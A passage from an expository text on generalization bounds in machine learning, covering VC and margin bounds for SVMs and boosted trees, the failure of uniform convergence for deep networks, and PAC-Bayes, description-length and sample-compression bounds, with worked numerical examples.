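The standard proof then introduces a second sample of n examples from the same source. A classifier that fits the first sample perfectly but has error ε will, at least half the time, make εn/2 or more mistakes on the second. Each mistake was equally likely to fall in either sample, so the chance that all of them fall in the second is at most 2^(−εn/2). Multiplying by the number of labelings of all 2n points gives a total failure probability of at most 2·(2en/v)^v·2^(−εn/2).

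If a linear classifier fits 100,000 training examples perfectly, the VC bound with δ = 0.05 limits its error on new data to about 15% for 784 pixels and 0.6% for 20 features. Linear models with few features can therefore get a useful guarantee that doesn't depend on the margin.

The resulting rate, v·ln(n/v)/n, can't be improved for halfspaces in general. Kontorovich and Larsen (2026), in *A Fine-Grained Understanding of Uniform Convergence for Halfspaces*, prove that in two or more dimensions, for some data source, a halfspace can fit the training data perfectly and still have an error of that order. Lines through the origin of the plane are an exception, because any such line that fits the data has an error of at most ln(2/δ)/n, or 0.004% in the example.

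### Why a margin removes the dimension

The VC bound is useless for an SVM with an RBF kernel because the kernel's feature space has infinitely many dimensions. Yet such SVMs often do well on new data, as Grønlund, Kamma and Larsen (2020) point out in *Near-Tight Margin-Based Generalization Bounds for Support Vector Machines*.

Requiring a margin sharply reduces the number of points that halfspaces can label in every way. Take k points x₁, …, x_k of length at most 1, and suppose that for every choice of labels σ₁, …, σ_k, each +1 or −1, some halfspace through the origin achieves margin γ on all k points. Let w be that halfspace's unit weight vector.

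1. Each σᵢ(w·xᵢ) is at least γ, so adding them up gives w·(σ₁x₁ + … + σ_kx_k) ≥ kγ. The signed sum in brackets must therefore have length at least kγ.
2. Now choose the signs by flipping coins. On average the cross terms cancel, so the average squared length of the signed sum is the total of the points' squared lengths, which is at most k. Some choice of signs therefore gives a length of at most √k.
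3. Both statements can hold only if kγ ≤ √k, which means k ≤ 1/γ².

Halfspaces with a margin of 0.1 can label at most 100 points in every possible way, even in infinitely many dimensions. *Margin in Abstract Spaces* (2026) describes margin-based learning as one of the main settings in which generalization doesn't depend on the number of parameters.

The limit on length matters because multiplying every input by ten also multiplies the margin by ten. If inputs have length up to R, γ/R replaces γ in the bounds. With an RBF kernel, every input has length 1 in feature space, because its similarity to itself is 1.

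### The exact rate for halfspaces

Bartlett and Shawe-Taylor proved the first margin bounds for SVMs in 1999. When all n training examples have a margin of at least γ, the main term of their bound is (ln n)²/(γ²n). Grønlund and colleagues removed one of the two ln n factors in 2020.

Their proof shows another way that a margin removes the dimension from the bound. They randomly project the data and the weight vector into about ln(n)/γ² dimensions, then round the weight vector to a point on a grid. Both steps change w·x slightly, but an example with a large margin usually stays on the correct side. The grid has finitely many points, so the argument for N candidates applies.

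Larsen and Schalburg noticed that this proof counted the rounding errors on training data and on new data separately, although they largely cancel. Let E be the error on new data, and let L be the margin loss, the share of training examples with a margin of at most γ. Their theorem states that there is a constant c such that, for inputs of length at most 1 and with probability at least 1 − δ, every halfspace and every γ from 1/√n to 1 satisfy

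E ≤ L + c·[ √( L·( ln(e/L)/(γ²n) + ln(e/δ)/n ) ) + ln(eγ²n)/(γ²n) + ln(e/δ)/n ].

The terms have different roles:

- L counts the training examples that fall short of the margin. Raising γ increases L but shrinks the terms that contain γ²n.
- The square root allows for chance variation in L. It is zero when L is zero.
- ln(eγ²n)/(γ²n) is the cost of choosing among all halfspaces with that margin, and it remains even when L is zero.
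- ln(e/δ)/n is the cost of higher confidence, and it is usually tiny.

If 100,000 examples all have length 1 and margins above 0.1, then L = 0 and γ²n = 1,000, so the main term is ln(1,000e)/1,000, or about 0.0079. The confidence term for δ = 0.05 is 0.00004, so the error is at most about 0.0079c. If 5% of the examples fall short of that margin, the bound becomes 0.05 + 0.022c. Because the theorem holds for every γ at once, a user can wait until after training to pick the γ that gives the lowest bound.

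Grønlund and colleagues had already proved a lower bound of the same form, so this rate is exact up to constants. This means that for some data source, some halfspace with the stated margins has an error that large. On other data the error may be far smaller.

### What the constant does

Larsen and Schalburg prove that c exists but give no value for it. If c were 1, the error in the example would be at most 0.8%. If c were 10, the limit would be 8%, and if c were above about 63, the limit would be no better than guessing between two classes. The theorem therefore can't give a numerical error guarantee for an actual SVM, but it does show that halving the margin takes four times as much data to keep the main term the same, whatever c is.

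Hanneke and Kontorovich (2026), in *Sharp margin-based generalization bounds for realizable SVM*, do provide a constant. Their theorem covers an SVM without an intercept whose training data can be separated perfectly. With r as the length of the longest training input, its error is at most

(648/n)·(r²/γ² + ln(1/δ)).

The main term no longer contains a logarithm. This is consistent with the lower bound, because that bound concerns the worst halfspace with a given margin, and the SVM may return a different one.

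| Result | Main term when L = 0 | Value for γ = 0.1, n = 100,000 | Constant in front |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartlett and Shawe-Taylor, 1999 | (ln n)²/(γ²n) | 0.13 | not given |
| Grønlund and colleagues, 2020 | ln n/(γ²n) | 0.012 | not given |
| Larsen and Schalburg, 2025 | ln(eγ²n)/(γ²n) | 0.0079 | not given |
| Hanneke and Kontorovich, 2026 (SVM only) | 1/(γ²n) | 0.001 | 648 |

In the example, Hanneke and Kontorovich's bound is 67%, which is vacuous. For 784-pixel images, the VC bound of 15% is much better, even though it ignores the margin. Lowering the margin bound to 5% would take either about 1.3 million examples or a margin of about 0.5.

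An older type of bound gives a tighter limit here, even though it shrinks more slowly as the sample grows. It uses Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class can match labels chosen by coin flips. For halfspaces, the calculation is the same as step 2 above. The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) gives the complexity term as 2BR/√n, where B is the largest allowed length of the weight vector when the required margin is scaled to 1. A margin of 0.1 corresponds to B = 10, so with R = 1 the term is 20/√100,000, or 6.3%. The confidence term adds roughly one percentage point, bringing the limit to 7% to 8%.

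That guarantee is usable for a kernel SVM if the user fixes B before training, but it weakens quickly with fewer examples or a smaller margin. The limit exceeds 20% with 10,000 examples, and it exceeds 60% with 100,000 examples and a margin of 0.01. For a margin of 0.1, Hanneke and Kontorovich's faster rate gives a tighter limit only at around ten million examples.

### Margins for voting trees

A tree ensemble that classifies by weighted vote also has a margin on each example, measured in votes rather than distance. If the weights add up to 1, the margin is the total weight of the trees that classify the example correctly minus the total weight of those that don't. If 80 of 100 equally weighted trees are right, the margin is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

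Interest in these margins began with AdaBoost, a boosting algorithm that trains each new tree mainly on the examples the current vote gets wrong. Freund and Schapire's original bound on its test error grew with the number of trees. But in 1998, Schapire and colleagues reported that test error sometimes kept falling as AdaBoost added trees, even after training error had reached zero. They found that margins were still growing, and proved a bound that depends on margins but not on the number of trees.

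Their proof samples trees from the ensemble, as an opinion poll samples voters. It draws N trees at random, each with probability equal to its weight, and gives each draw an equal vote. For any given input, the sample's average vote differs from the full weighted vote by more than θ/2 with probability at most 2e^(−θ²N/8). With θ = 0.5 and 400 draws, that probability is less than one in 100,000. An ensemble of 10,000 trees with large margins therefore behaves much like one of 400, and there are far fewer 400-tree ensembles to count.

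Larsen and Schalburg (2025) found the exact rate in *Tight Margin-Based Generalization Bounds for Voting Classifiers over Finite Hypothesis Sets*. The bound has the same form as the one for halfspaces. If H is the number of different trees the learner can choose from, and every training margin exceeds θ, the main term is

ln(H)·ln(θ²n/ln H)/(θ²n).

The bound applies to every weighted vote, regardless of how it was trained, including random forests that classify by vote. *Margin-Based Generalization Lower Bounds for Boosted Classifiers* (Grønlund, Kamma and colleagues, 2019) showed that every learning algorithm has errors of order ln(H)/(θ²n) on at least one data source where large margins are possible.

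### Do margins explain why boosting works?

Breiman challenged the margin explanation in 1999 with arc-gv, a boosting algorithm that maximizes the smallest margin in the training set. In his experiments, arc-gv produced larger margins than AdaBoost overall but usually had higher test error. He also noted that the margin bounds were "greater than one in all practical cases".

Reyzin and Schapire found a flaw in that comparison in 2006. Breiman had given both algorithms trees with the same number of leaves, but arc-gv's trees were deeper, which may have made them more prone to overfitting. When Reyzin and Schapire repeated the experiment with single-comparison stumps, arc-gv still had the larger minimum margin, but AdaBoost had better margins overall and lower test error. Gao and Zhou (2013), in *On the Doubt about Margin Explanation of Boosting*, strengthened the theoretical case for this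 reply by proving a bound that uses the whole margin distribution and is sharper than Breiman's, which uses only the minimum margin.

Later experiments are harder to reconcile with the margin explanation. Martinez and Gray (2019), in *On the Insufficiency of the Large Margins Theory*, kept an ensemble's trees fixed and used linear programming to find new weights that maintained or improved every training margin. Test error did not reliably improve, and differences in tree depth cannot explain this because the trees were the same.

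Grønlund, Kamma and Larsen (2020), in *Margins are Insufficient for Explaining Gradient Boosting*, compared AdaBoost with the widely used gradient booster LightGBM on a forest-cover dataset. LightGBM had much smaller margins and deeper trees, yet slightly lower test error. They traced the small margins to trees that output values near zero for almost all examples. If one tree classifies an example correctly with an output of 1, and t − 1 equally weighted trees then output 0, the example's margin falls to 1/t even though no tree favored the wrong class.

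The refined bound accounts for the size of each tree's outputs. In the most favourable cases, its penalty grows as 1/θ instead of 1/θ² as margins shrink. Its ranking of the two boosters also matched their test errors much better.

None of these experiments contradicts a theorem, because an upper bound doesn't determine which of two classifiers has the lower error. But they count against the stronger claim that larger margins, with tree complexity held equal, lead to lower error. Large margins guarantee low error when the data are plentiful, but margins don't fully explain how well boosting works.

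### Numbers for boosted trees

Exact rates are useful for comparing algorithms in the worst case. *Tight Generalization Bound for AdaBoost* (Høgsgaard, 2026) settles AdaBoost's rate when the trees come from a class of VC dimension v, using an idea that arose from work with ChatGPT 5.5. If each new tree beats guessing by at least γ on the reweighted training data, the main term of the error bound for n training examples is v·ln(nγ²/v)/(nγ²). Other boosting algorithms achieve v/(nγ²), so AdaBoost is worse by a logarithmic factor on the hardest data.

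Margin bounds mostly give weak guarantees for particular ensembles. Suppose a learner chooses from 200,000 stumps (100 features, 1,000 thresholds each and two directions) and has 100,000 examples, all with margins of at least 0.1. Gao and Zhou's bound, which has explicit constants, limits the error to 278%. A Rademacher bound with standard constants limits it to about 32% if the user fixes the margin in advance. If all the margins were at least 0.5, the bounds would fall to about 11% and 7%.

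Larger trees make the bounds much looser. A tree with 256 leaves contains 255 comparisons, and if each is chosen from 100,000 possibilities, ln H is roughly 3,000. Larsen and Schalburg's theorem applies only when θ exceeds √(e·ln(H)/n), which is about 0.29 here, so it gives no bound at a margin of 0.1, whatever the constant.

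## Why do the same bounds say so little about deep networks?

Classical bounds rely on a class of models being able to fit only some labelings of the data. Large networks can fit almost any labeling, so bounds based on network size alone are vacuous. Margin bounds also hold for deep networks, but they are usually vacuous too when computed, and in one set of experiments they grew with the training set. Depth alone doesn't explain these failures, because the same kind of failure can occur in a linear classifier with far more features than training examples.

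### Networks can fit random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained standard image networks on a copy of CIFAR-10 with every label replaced by a random one. They used stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts the weights after each small batch of examples, with the same settings as for the true labels. The networks memorized nearly all the random labels, even though these had nothing to do with the pictures. Training took longer than on the true labels, but only by a small constant factor.

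The table gives results without explicit regularization, meaning without extra measures against overfitting such as weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

| Network | Weights | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1.65 million | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | 1.39 million | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
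| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1.74 million | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | 1.21 million | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

On ImageNet, a larger Inception network fitted 95.2% of about a million random labels drawn from 1,000 classes. Networks could even fit random labels to pictures of pure noise.

A bound that depends only on the architecture, the number of training examples and the training error gives the same limit for both Inception runs, because the two runs share all three. The network trained on random labels is wrong on about 90% of new images, so a valid limit must be at least that high. Such a limit is useless for the network trained on true labels, whose error is 14%.

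Rademacher complexity has the same problem. These networks can match nearly any labels chosen by coin flips, so their complexity is close to its maximum of 1.

Much smaller networks have enough capacity too. Zhang and colleagues proved that a ReLU network with one hidden layer and 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n inputs with d features. For the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, each with 3,072 values, this is about 103,000 weights. Their construction projects the images onto a line where no two coincide and gives each image a hidden unit that switches on just before it. Each unit affects only the images beyond its threshold, so one can move along the line and choose each output weight to fit the next label.

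Explicit regularization doesn't explain the good results on true labels. Inception reached 85.75% test accuracy without weight decay or random cropping of the training images, and 89.05% with both. With weight decay, Inception and the fully connected networks still fitted the random labels perfectly, although AlexNet no longer did.

The experiment rules out explanations that rely on the architecture alone, but *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that this result doesn't show that deep networks can't generalize. A support vector machine with an RBF kernel can also fit any labels on distinct inputs, but margin bounds still apply to it because fitting arbitrary labels usually requires a small margin. So a margin bound might also work for networks, even though bounds based on size fail.

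### A margin bound for deep networks

Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, proved a bound of this kind. The margin of a training example is now the score of its correct class minus the highest score of any other class. With probability at least 1 − δ over the n training examples, every network and every γ > 0 satisfy

error on new data ≤ L + Õ( ‖X‖·R·ln W/(γn) + √(ln(1/δ)/n) ).

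The symbol Õ means that the formula leaves out constants and some logarithmic factors. The other terms are:

- L is the share of training examples with a margin of at most γ.
- ‖X‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared lengths of the inputs. If every input has length B, it equals B√n, and the main term becomes B·R·ln W/(γ√n).
- W is the largest number of units in any layer, counting the input.
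- R is the spectral complexity of the network.

For a ReLU network with layers 1 to k,

R = (s₁ × … × s_k) × [ (b₁/s₁)^(2/3) + … + (b_k/s_k)^(2/3) ]^(3/2).

Here sᵢ is the spectral norm of layer i, so the first factor is the product that bounds the network's Lipschitz constant. bᵢ measures how far the layer's weight matrix is from a reference matrix chosen before training, such as the zero matrix. It is the sum, over all units in the layer, of the distance between each unit's incoming weights and their reference values.

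For a single layer with one weight vector w and a zero reference, R is the length of w. The main term is then the same as in the classical bound for linear classifiers, except for the logarithm.

With several wide layers, R is large even for a network whose Lipschitz constant is 1. Suppose a network has five orthogonal layers of width 1,024 and the reference matrices are zero. Every spectral norm is 1, and every bᵢ is 1,024 because each unit's incoming weights have length 1. R is then 5^(3/2) × 1,024, or about 11,400. With 60,000 examples and margins equal to the length of the inputs, the main term is about 47, even without its constants and logarithms, so the bound is vacuous. Reducing that term to 1 would require about 131 million examples.

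Bartlett and colleagues used the bound mainly to compare training runs. They trained AlexNet on CIFAR-10 with true labels and with random labels, and the raw margins in the two runs looked much alike. Raw margins mean little by themselves, because doubling the last layer's weights doubles every margin without changing any prediction. It also doubles R when the reference is zero, so dividing the margins by R removes the effect. After this normalization, the network trained on true labels had clearly larger margins.

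The normalized margins also matched the difficulty of other tasks. They were much larger on MNIST than on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, where the network had a high test error, they were about as small as on CIFAR-10 with random labels. During training, the product of the spectral norms kept growing after the gap between training and test error had levelled off, but dividing it by the margins removed that growth. So the bound reflects something relevant to generalization that network size does not, even though its value is vacuous.

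### More data can make the bounds worse

As the training set grows, a useful bound should shrink at roughly the same rate as the test error. In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) tested whether bounds do this for five-layer, fully connected networks of width 1,024. They trained the networks on different numbers of MNIST images, updating the weights after each image. To make runs with different amounts of data comparable, they stopped each run once 99% of the training images had a margin of at least 10.

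Test error fell in proportion to m^−0.43, where m is the number of training images. The bound of Bartlett and colleagues and a similar one by Neyshabur and colleagues grew at least as fast as m^0.68. With ten times as many images, the error fell by 63% while the bounds became at least 4.8 times as large.

Both bounds have √m in the denominator, but their numerators grew faster. The product of the spectral norms grew in proportion to m, and the distance between the trained weights and their starting values grew at least as fast as m^0.4. Nagarajan and Kolter also tried larger values of γ, and the bounds still grew.

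A standard bound based on VC dimension does shrink with more data. It is proportional to depth × width/√m, where m is the number of training examples, and for these networks and all 60,000 MNIST images it is about 21 before constants. Bounds that use norms instead of network size were supposed to improve on this, but they introduced quantities that depend on m.

The growth depends on how the network is trained. The bounds improved when Nagarajan and Kolter used larger batches. But they suspected a deeper problem with uniform convergence, the method used to derive all these bounds.

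### Uniform convergence can fail for a linear classifier

Nagarajan and Kolter showed that the problem can be fundamental by constructing a linear classifier that predicts new data well, even though every uniform convergence bound of the usual kind is nearly vacuous for it.

Each input has a few informative features and D noisy ones, where D is much larger than the number of training examples m. The informative part is 2yu, where y is the label (+1 or −1) and u is a fixed vector of length 1/√m. The noisy part is Gaussian, with a squared length of about 32. Training starts from zero weights and takes one gradient step, so the learned weight vector is the sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by its label. The classifier behaves as follows:

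- On every input, the informative features add 4 to the total in favour of the correct label.
- On a new input, the noisy features add a random amount with standard deviation 32√(m/D). If D is 1,024m, this is 1, and the noise outweighs the signal about once in 30,000 inputs.
- On a training example, the noise also meets its own copy in the weights, which adds about 32. The total is about 36 in favour of the correct label, so the classifier fits the training data perfectly.

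If we reverse the sign of the noise in every training example and leave the informative features and labels alone, the total becomes 4 − 32 = −28, and the classifier misclassifies every example. But Gaussian noise is symmetric, so this altered set was as likely to be drawn for training as the original.

A uniform convergence bound must limit the gap between error on a sample and error on new data for every classifier in the class at once, for all but a fraction δ of samples. Here the classifier's error is almost 0 on new data and 100% on the altered set, so any bound that covers this classifier and the altered set must be close to 1.

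Excluding the troublesome samples doesn't help. With δ = 1/4, the bound can exclude up to a quarter of all samples. At most another quarter have an altered version that is excluded, so at least half of all samples remain together with their altered versions.

The bound remains nearly vacuous even if the class contains only classifiers that training produces, all of which have a tiny error on new data. Choosing a better norm therefore cannot make the bound useful.

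Classical margin bounds fail here too. For inputs scaled to length 1, the best ones have a main term of roughly 1/(γ²m). In this example the margin γ shrinks as m grows, and γ²m stays at about 1.1, so the bounds don't improve. The classifier has only one layer, so the failure comes from having many more weights than examples rather than from depth.

A second experiment produced the same effect in a ReLU network. The inputs had 1,000 features, with one class spread over a sphere of radius 1 and the other over a sphere of radius 1.1. Nagarajan and Kolter trained a network with one hidden layer of 100,000 units on training sets of about 4,000 to 65,000 examples. Its test error fell in proportion to m^−0.5, where m is the number of training examples. They then moved each training point to the nearest point on the other sphere and switched its label. These altered sets follow the same distribution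 as the originals, but the network misclassified them completely.

Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that SGD generally finds decision boundaries that are simple on a large scale but have tiny distortions around the training points. These distortions hardly affect new inputs, but they make uniform convergence fail.

### Can uniform convergence be rescued?

Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge that uniform convergence might still work for networks trained with explicit regularization such as weight decay. Their proof also covers only two-sided bounds, which limit the difference between the two errors in either direction. A one-sided bound would limit only how much worse the classifier does on new data, so its error on the altered set would not matter. They add that existing techniques, including those usually stated as one-sided, lead to two-sided bounds.

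Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, apply uniform convergence to a surrogate, a second predictor that behaves much like the trained one. They split the gap between the trained model's error on new data and its training error into three parts:

1. the difference between the two models' errors on new data
2. the gap between the surrogate's error on new data and its training error
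3. the difference between the two models' training errors.

Uniform convergence only has to limit the second part, and other arguments can handle the rest.

The main example is linear regression with more features than data points, using the shortest weight vector that fits the data exactly. Uniform convergence provably fails for this predictor. The surrogate is the weight vector that the same procedure would produce if the labels contained no noise.

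Suppose the noise has variance σ². Under suitable conditions on the features, the original predictor has a squared error of 0 on the training data and about σ² on new data. The surrogate has an error of about σ² on both, so the gap between its training and test errors is almost zero.

Negrea and colleagues also treat an example modelled on Nagarajan and Kolter's, where discarding a few bits of information produces a surrogate that works. Uniform convergence can therefore still be part of the explanation. But the surrogate in the regression example requires noise-free labels, which nobody has in practice, so this argument doesn't give a numerical bound for a real model.

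### Which measures track the error?

A vacuous bound could still help choose between networks if it ranked them correctly. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) tested more than 40 measures on over 10,000 convolutional networks. Their main comparison used 2,187 networks trained on CIFAR-10, one for every combination of three values for each of seven settings, including depth, width, batch size and weight decay. They trained the networks to nearly the same training loss, because otherwise that loss alone could have predicted which did better.

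They scored each measure by how well it ranked the networks by generalization gap, the difference between test and training error. The score, Kendall's τ, is 1 if the measure orders every pair of networks correctly, −1 if it orders every pair incorrectly, and about 0 if the measure is unrelated to the gap. They also calculated an average score for networks that differ in only one setting, which makes it harder for a measure to score well just by tracking depth, for example.

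| Measure | τ over all networks | Average τ when one setting changes |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral bound | −0.537 | −0.434 |
| Distance from starting weights | −0.263 | −0.341 |
| VC dimension | −0.251 | −0.154 |
| Norm of the weights | 0.073 | 0.052 |
| 1/margin | 0.124 | 0.121 |
| PAC-Bayes bound | 0.293 | 0.360 |
| Path norm | 0.373 | 0.311 |
| Sharpness bound | 0.400 | 0.398 |
| Sharpness, scaled to each weight | 0.484 | 0.516 |

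The path norm combines the products of the weights along every route through the network. Sharpness measures how small a change in the weights noticeably raises the training error. PAC-Bayes bounds use a related idea, with random changes to the weights.

The spectral bound, a version of the one by Bartlett and colleagues, did worst. Its τ of −0.537 means it ranked about 77% of pairs in the wrong order. When only depth changed, its τ was −0.908. Deeper networks generalized better in this study, but the bound multiplies in another spectral norm for every layer.

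This result is compatible with the earlier success of normalized margins. Bartlett and colleagues compared learning with memorization, where test errors differ greatly. Jiang and colleagues compared networks that had all learned from true labels, and the bound was misleading about the smaller differences in their test errors. As with boosting, a bad ranking doesn't contradict the theorem.

Even ranking by the best measure in the table put many networks in the wrong order. For comparison, ranking the networks by their true gaps plus random noise with a standard deviation of two percentage points gave a τ of 0.714.

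### No formula is accurate for every algorithm and data source

Researchers may still find a better measure, but *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2023) proves a limit for any formula that estimates a model's error on new data from the model, its training set and the class it came from. If the class has a large VC dimension d and the training set has at most d/2 examples, no such formula is accurate to better than about 1/8 for all learning algorithms and data sources.

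To see why, take d inputs that the class can label in every possible way, and choose the true labels by coin flips. The training set contains at most half of these inputs. Now compare two learners:

- One ignores the data and always outputs the same labeling, which happens to be the true one. Its error is 0.
- The other picks at random among all the labelings that fit the training set. It gets about half of the unseen inputs wrong, so its error is about 1/4 or more.

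In both cases the formula receives a random labeling and a training set that agrees with it. Because these inputs look exactly alike, the formula must give the same estimate whether the error is 0 or 1/4. That estimate is off by at least 1/8 in one of the two cases.

In the version with d/2 examples, the failure affects about half of all combinations of algorithm and data source. The data could be ordinary photographs, as long as nothing is known about how the labels relate to the pictures.

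Information about the learning algorithm helps only to some extent. An algorithm may do well whenever the true model lies in a part of the class that it favours, but a small training set from outside that part can look just like one from inside it. The algorithm then returns a favoured model in both cases, which is right in one and wrong in the other. In one family of problems with 11 labels, the true error is always either 0 or 10/11. For each algorithm in the family and any formula for estimating this error, there are data sources on which the formula is off by at least 0.45 more than 40% of the time, which is not much better than flipping a coin between the two possible values.

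These theorems don't make any existing bound invalid, and they leave several routes open:

- A bound can be accurate for a restricted set of data sources, if someone states which ones.
- It can be accurate for an algorithm that is unable to learn certain kinds of problems.
- It can happen to be accurate for a particular network and dataset.
- Held-out data can reveal the error directly, because the theorem covers only formulas that use the training set.

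Gastpar and colleagues acknowledge disagreement over which published bounds their results cover and over whether a bound must be accurate in every case. Bounds for classical models aren't accurate in every case either. A support vector machine with an RBF kernel has infinite VC dimension, so the first theorem also applies to it. Its margin bound is useful because some real datasets have large margins, but the bound is loose on the others. A useful bound for deep networks would need a similar property, one that real data often has and that makes the bound small.

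One popular explanation for deep networks' low error on new data is that SGD favours the simplest of the many networks that fit the training data, for example those with small weights. In *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) argue that this relies on an unstated assumption, because the classical theorems concern the simplicity of a whole class of models and no theorem connects the simplicity of an individual model with low error on new data. Norm-based bounds do connect the two, but only through the class of all networks with small norms, and for deep networks that class is still too rich to give a useful bound.

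### Recent bounds for unmodified networks

The most encouraging recent result is for networks with one hidden layer. In *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks*, Lei and Xie (2026) measure how far training moves each hidden unit's incoming weights, multiply that distance by the size of the unit's output weight, and add up the results. Units whose incoming weights barely move, or whose output weights are small, contribute little. This part of the bound depends directly on the network's width only through a logarithmic factor, whereas several earlier bounds contained the square root of the width.

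Lei and Xie trained ordinary ReLU networks with SGD on two binary classification tasks, telling the digit 1 from 7 and aeroplanes from cars. The widest network had 262,144 hidden units and about 268 million weights, and was trained on only 13,007 images. They report that their bounds stay below 1 for heavily overparameterized networks, which they did not modify after training.

However, the paper calls any bound on the error rate below 1 non-vacuous, although guessing between two equally common classes has an error rate of only 0.5. Its theorem also doesn't cover networks with more than one hidden layer.

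*The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) still describes norm-based bounds as vacuous for overparameterized networks in general. *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds* (2026) derives bounds by adding random noise to the weights, but these bounds still depend mainly on the spectral complexity and the margin.

*Bound to Disagree* (Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, 2026) compares the main types of bound for deep networks. According to the paper, norm-based bounds can be computed for any trained network but are vacuous. PAC-Bayes and compression bounds can give useful numbers, but only for models that meet extra conditions, such as having a short description. The paper obtains non-vacuous bounds for unmodified deep networks with a different method, which requires a simpler surrogate model and additional unlabeled data.

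## Which generalization bounds give useful numbers for deep networks?

Generalization bounds can give useful numbers for deep networks if they depend on how much information training put into the network rather than on how many weights it has. For some language models with billions of weights, the bound is now within a few percentage points of the measured error. Nearly all of these bounds apply to a network that researchers have compressed, randomized or trained in a special way. The tightest bounds for language models count only a tiny update to an existing model, not the existing model's own weights.

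### Charging for surprise instead of size

The earlier argument treats all N candidate models alike. A more flexible version gives each model h its own weight P(h), chosen before anyone looks at the data. These weights are called the prior and must add up to at most 1.

For one model fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality says that its error on new data exceeds its error on n training examples by t or more with probability at most e^(−2nt²). Setting this equal to δ·P(h) and solving for t gives a theorem that Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, use for language models. With probability at least 1 − δ, every model h satisfies

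error on new data ≤ training error + √( (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) ).

The total chance of failure is at most δ because the weights add up to at most 1. The term ln(1/P(h)) is larger for models with less prior weight. For a model with a prior weight of one in a million, it is 13.8, regardless of how many parameters the model has. If all N candidates have weight 1/N, the term is ln N, as before.

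The choice of prior can determine whether the bound is useful. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* applies the bound to prompts that ask a language model to detect hate speech. A prompt's prior weight is the probability that a language model assigns to its text. For one handwritten prompt and 160 examples, the bound on error was 82% when that probability was computed with no preceding text and 64% when it was computed after a sentence describing the task. Both bounds are vacuous for a yes-or-no question. The lowest bound was 47%, for the shorter prompt "Is this hate speech?", which had a test error of 11%.

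### Description-length bounds

One general-purpose prior gives more weight to models that fit in a short file. Suppose a fixed program can rebuild the model from a file of C bits, and no valid file is the beginning of another. Kraft's inequality then guarantees that the weights P(h) = 2^(−C) add up to at most 1. With these weights, ln(1/P(h)) equals C·ln 2, so each bit adds about 0.69 to it. Ordinary compressed files can be the beginning of other files, so Lotfi and colleagues add 2 ln C to account for encoding the file's length.

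With 60,000 training images and 95% confidence, a network that fits in 1,000 bytes has a penalty of about 21.5 percentage points. A network with millions of weights can fit in a file that small if training changes it in only a few ways. For example, a program can generate the starting weights from a known random seed, and training can then adjust a few hundred numbers, which a fixed random matrix turns into changes to all the weights. The file needs to store only those numbers, rounded to a handful of possible values.

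### PAC-Bayes bounds

PAC-Bayes bounds cover a distribution Q over networks instead of a single network. The classifier draws a new network from Q for every prediction. Bazinet and colleagues state McAllester's version of the theorem, which for error rates says that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every Q satisfies

average error on new data ≤ average training error + √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / (2n) ).

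KL(Q‖P) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln(Q(h)/P(h)) over networks h drawn from Q. It grows as Q moves away from the prior P or becomes more concentrated. If Q puts all its probability on a single network h, the divergence equals ln(1/P(h)), and the bound matches the earlier theorem except for a small extra logarithmic term.

Randomizing the weights lowers the KL divergence in the bound because a network that tolerates noise can work without precise weights. Suppose the prior for each weight is a Gaussian with standard deviation 1, centred on the weight's starting value, and training doesn't change the weight's mean. If the network works with noise of standard deviation 1 in that weight, the weight adds nothing to the divergence. It adds 0.32 if the noise can have a standard deviation of at most 0.5, and 4.1 if the limit is 0.01. A network can therefore have a million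 weights that tolerate noise of standard deviation 1 without those weights increasing the bound.

Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, used a PAC-Bayes bound to obtain the first non-vacuous bounds for modern networks with more weights than training examples. They trained each network by SGD as usual, then ran SGD again to minimize the bound by adjusting the mean and noise level of every weight. On a two-class version of MNIST, their bounds on test error ranged from 16% to 22%. These were much looser than the bound of about 3% they obtained from held-out images, but by their calculation a bound based on VC dimension is vacuous on this task once the first layer has just 72 units.

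### Sample compression

Another way to measure how much information a model took from its training data is to count the examples that determine it. Littlestone and Warmuth founded this theory, called sample compression, in 1986. It applies directly to support vector machines. Retraining on only the support vectors gives the same classifier, so the other training points serve as new data.

Suppose an SVM has k support vectors among n training examples and classifies the other n − k correctly. The bound then follows in three steps:

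1. If someone had named the positions of the k support vectors in advance, a classifier with error above ε would get all the other examples right with probability at most e^(−ε(n − k)).
2. Nobody named them in advance, so the proof must allow for every possible choice of k positions, written C(n, k), and for all n + 1 possible values of k.
3. Setting the total probability to δ gives ε = (ln C(n, k) + ln((n + 1)/δ))/(n − k).

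With 10,000 examples, 100 support vectors and δ = 0.05, the error is at most 5.7%. With 1,000 support vectors, the bound rises to 36%. The formula doesn't include the number of features or the kernel.

An ordinary deep network changes if it trains on a small part of its data, so the argument doesn't apply to it. *Sample Compression for Self Certified Continual Learning* (2025) notes that deep networks had no sample compression scheme until recently. The gap closed when Paccagnan and colleagues introduced Pick-To-Learn, a training procedure that works with any type of model. *Sample Compression Unleashed* (2024) describes its steps:

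1. Start with a fixed initial network and an empty set of chosen examples.
2. Test the network on the training data and add the example with the largest loss to the chosen set.
3. Train the network on the chosen set only.
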